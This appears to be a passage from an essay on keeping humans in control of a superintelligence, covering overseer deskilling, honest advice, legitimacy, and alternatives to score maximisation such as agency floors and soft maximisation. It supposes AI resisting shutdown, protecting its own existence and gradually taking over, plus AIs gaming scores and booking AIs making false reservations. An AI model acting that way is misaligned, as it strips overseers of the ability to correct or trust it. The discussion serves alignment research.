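Giving people control over a superintelligence is no use if they can't tell when to use it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors who read medical scans could lose their independent judgement. Junior doctors learn from scans that an AI has already annotated, while senior doctors get less practice at working alone. Both become worse at catching the AI's errors, and the AI then learns from their agreement with it. Tests that measure only how well doctor and AI do together would miss this, because the joint results could stay good even as the doctors' own judgement declined.

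Trivedi and colleagues argue that people need the skills and information to use their authority, as well as the formal right to intervene. Keeping up those skills can cause harm. Suppose doctors miss 5% of tumours with an AI's help and 10% without it. If they read one scan in 20 alone for practice, they would miss 5.25% overall, or 2,500 more for every million tumours. The AI could avoid most of this harm by checking those scans after the doctor had given an opinion. Practice would be harder to arrange for decisions that come up once in a generation, such as whether to replace the AI.

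People also need honest information. A person's order and confirmation prove very little if the AI chose everything that person knew about the question. Heitzig and Potham's proposed penalty for false beliefs covers only what people believe about each other's behaviour, so the AI would need a wider duty of honesty. It would have to describe the options it advised against as fairly as the one it preferred, and admit what it did not know. Forethought suggests giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advisers, who could tell them how to keep power democratically distributed. This would be most useful if the advisers came from different developers, since copies of a single AI would all mislead people in the same way.

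A superintelligence could give everyone good information and still leave them nothing to decide together. Suppose it correctly predicts which tax system a country would choose after two years of debate, and imposes it immediately. The taxes are the same as they would have been, but nobody has had the chance to raise facts that only they knew, or to challenge the decision and demand reasons for it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that prediction is no substitute for taking part, and that an AI must follow legitimate procedures even when bypassing them would produce a better result.

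They also argue that an AI that treats people as things to predict would undermine itself, because people change their behaviour in response. In their example, three restaurant-booking AIs make false reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants still end the evening with empty tables. The argument is convincing for AIs of roughly equal ability, but less so for a superintelligence that could predict or prevent the responses of much weaker minds. Trivedi and colleagues think arrangements that people see as illegitimate tend to break down as people resist or withdraw. But that protects people only while they are able to resist, so a far more powerful AI might never have to involve them. Its designers would have to require it to involve them, on the grounds that people are entitled to a say.

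Those who prefer a single well-aligned AI reply that systems with many independent decision-makers are harder to oversee and have problems such as deadlock and collusion. Trivedi and colleagues accept this, but point out that a single AI with a subtle fault would have nothing to check it. Human institutions could provide that check without the need for rival superintelligences. One proposal is for the AI to act only with the agreement of a committee of ordinary people, morally improved people and minds running on computers. Critics object that an AI motivated to act will find a way to get the committee's agreement. Another proposal is for the AI to draft designs for new institutions and for the institution people trust most to choose one. The new institution would then choose from the next set of designs, and so on until the current institution saw no reason to change. The AI would still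 write every set of designs, so people would need to be able to add their own.

Institutions also need time. Without some delay, the most important collective decisions could be over before most people have heard of them. Forethought worries that the first country to claim the solar system's resources could multiply its energy supply a billionfold and outgrow every other country without using force. It therefore suggests delaying such claims, and slowing the development of superintelligence by keeping people involved in the decisions. It also wants AIs to obey the law and refuse to help with coups.

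### Alternatives to maximising

Much of this conflicts with maximising a score, because an AI that respects a right or a vote must sometimes accept a lower score. Four alternatives have the AI maximise less strictly or pursue a different goal.

| Alternative | Earlier failures it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Soft maximisation | Extreme measures for slight gains | Regular mistakes, and little protection against tricks that score very highly |
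| A floor under agency | The endless search for more options | No duty to improve people's lives, and a reason to inflate the score near the floor |
| Agency as one value among several | Endless waiting, unspent savings and untreated pain | Someone has to choose the values and how to trade them off |
| A blend with learned preferences | Useless switches, and four hated careers beating three loved ones | A reason to make people's wants predictable |

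Soft maximisation is the easiest to add, because it changes only how the AI chooses between actions it has already scored. But even with $\beta = 10$, an AI that made a million choices a day between actions one bit apart would get nearly 1,000 of them wrong. Soft maximisation also uses the same score, so it doesn't help Jill if her waiting 13 years for a career scores highest.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI could have a floor on human power instead of the goal of maximising it. The AI could then assist whoever it works for as long as human power does not decline in the long run. In one version, the AI must reject a plan if the total penalty it expects is higher than the total if people's present power continued forever. Suppose people have 2 bits of power, the AI's discount factor is 0.9 and the other parameters are 1. If people stay at 2 bits forever, the total penalty is 2.5. A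 plan that cuts them to 1 bit for one step and then returns them to 2 gives 2.75, so the AI must reject it. If the plan instead gives them 3 bits from the second step on, the total is about 1.6, and the AI may go ahead despite the temporary loss of power.

It also avoids some of the impossible situations that a fixed floor creates, because the comparison starts from whatever power people have now. After an earthquake, the AI has to maintain only the power that is left. But if the AI repeatedly overestimated the benefits of its plans, people could lose a little power each time, and each loss would lower the floor. While people were safely above the floor, the AI would have no reason to carve mountains to record their twitches. But if its other aims pushed them towards the floor, it could make up for a real loss of power by giving them a board of useless switches. The floor also applies to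 everyone's combined power, so one person could lose a lot while others gained. A separate floor for each person would prevent that, but would often be impossible to maintain when people's goals conflict.

Making agency one value among several would deal with Jill's case more directly. Suppose that in a given year she can either start a job she loves or keep her four careers open, which is worth 2 bits of agency. An AI that valued the year in the job as much as 3 bits would let her start, while one that valued it as much as 1 bit would make her wait. So somebody has to set an exchange rate between agency and each of the other values. Mitelut and colleagues want the protection of agency settled before optimisation begins. Otherwise, an AI might persuade people to give agency less and less weight. Fixing the weight in advance prevents this, but it also locks in one generation's view of how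 much agency matters.

An AI that combines maximising human agency with learned preferences gradually gives more weight to the goals people seem to have. If it learns quickly, it behaves like an ordinary assistant, and if it learns slowly, it mostly keeps people's options open.

Suppose the AI can either give Jill an 80% chance of any of her four careers or make engineering certain and close off the other three. With a reliability preference of 2, the first plan scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$ before taking the logarithm, whatever the weights are. The second plan's score is the weight the AI gives engineering, so the AI keeps all four careers open if it is 60% sure she wants to be an engineer, but closes off the other three if it is 70% sure. The AI can also raise its score by making her more certain to want engineering, the same incentive that worried critics of intent-aligned AI. A rule that it may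 never give one goal more than 60% of the weight would keep her options open in this case, but would waste effort when she had made up her mind.

These methods can be combined. For example, an AI could learn people's preferences and softly maximise them, subject to a floor under each person's agency and a fixed right to shut it down. That would avoid more of the earlier failures than any one method, but the safeguards could still conflict. If people voted to shut down an AI that ran the hospitals, obeying them would push some patients below the floor. The designers would have to decide in advance which safeguard takes priority. The right to shut down seems the better choice, since it would still work if they had defined the floor badly.

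### Would it take over whatever its aim?

Some sceptics think none of these designs would keep people in charge. Because power helps with almost any goal, they expect a superintelligence to resist being switched off and to take over the decisions that matter, even if its official aim is to serve people. It might do this gradually, leaving people free in areas it cared less about and then narrowing those areas. An AI that protected human agency may not be an exception. Heitzig and Potham expect theirs to protect its own existence and functioning, and an AI that had to prevent rival superintelligences would need to watch every laboratory that could build one.

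The argument shows that power is useful for most goals, but not that an AI would always take as much of it as possible. An AI with a limited task, or one that would rather lose its power than override a vote, would have a reason to stop. The sceptics' stronger point is that nobody yet knows how to give an AI such aims reliably. Developers cannot specify exactly what today's systems will pursue, and they might discover a mistake in a superintelligence's aims only when it refused to be corrected.

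*Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* questions whether humans would have enough autonomy even if alignment worked. Its author has discussed many pictures of a world in which it does, and found none that left enough room for human autonomy. This is weak evidence against the designs above, because such a world might exist even though one person has failed to imagine it. But people who share the worry have a simpler option: not building superintelligent agents at all. They would have to give up or postpone the cures and wealth such agents might bring, and find a way to stop everyone else from building them.

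Yudkowsky's proposal has the same problem. Even a superintelligence that faded away after setting up good rules would have to keep control of at least one important decision, whether anyone may build another. People could vote to give it that power for 20 years, but they would have to rely on it to give the power back afterwards.
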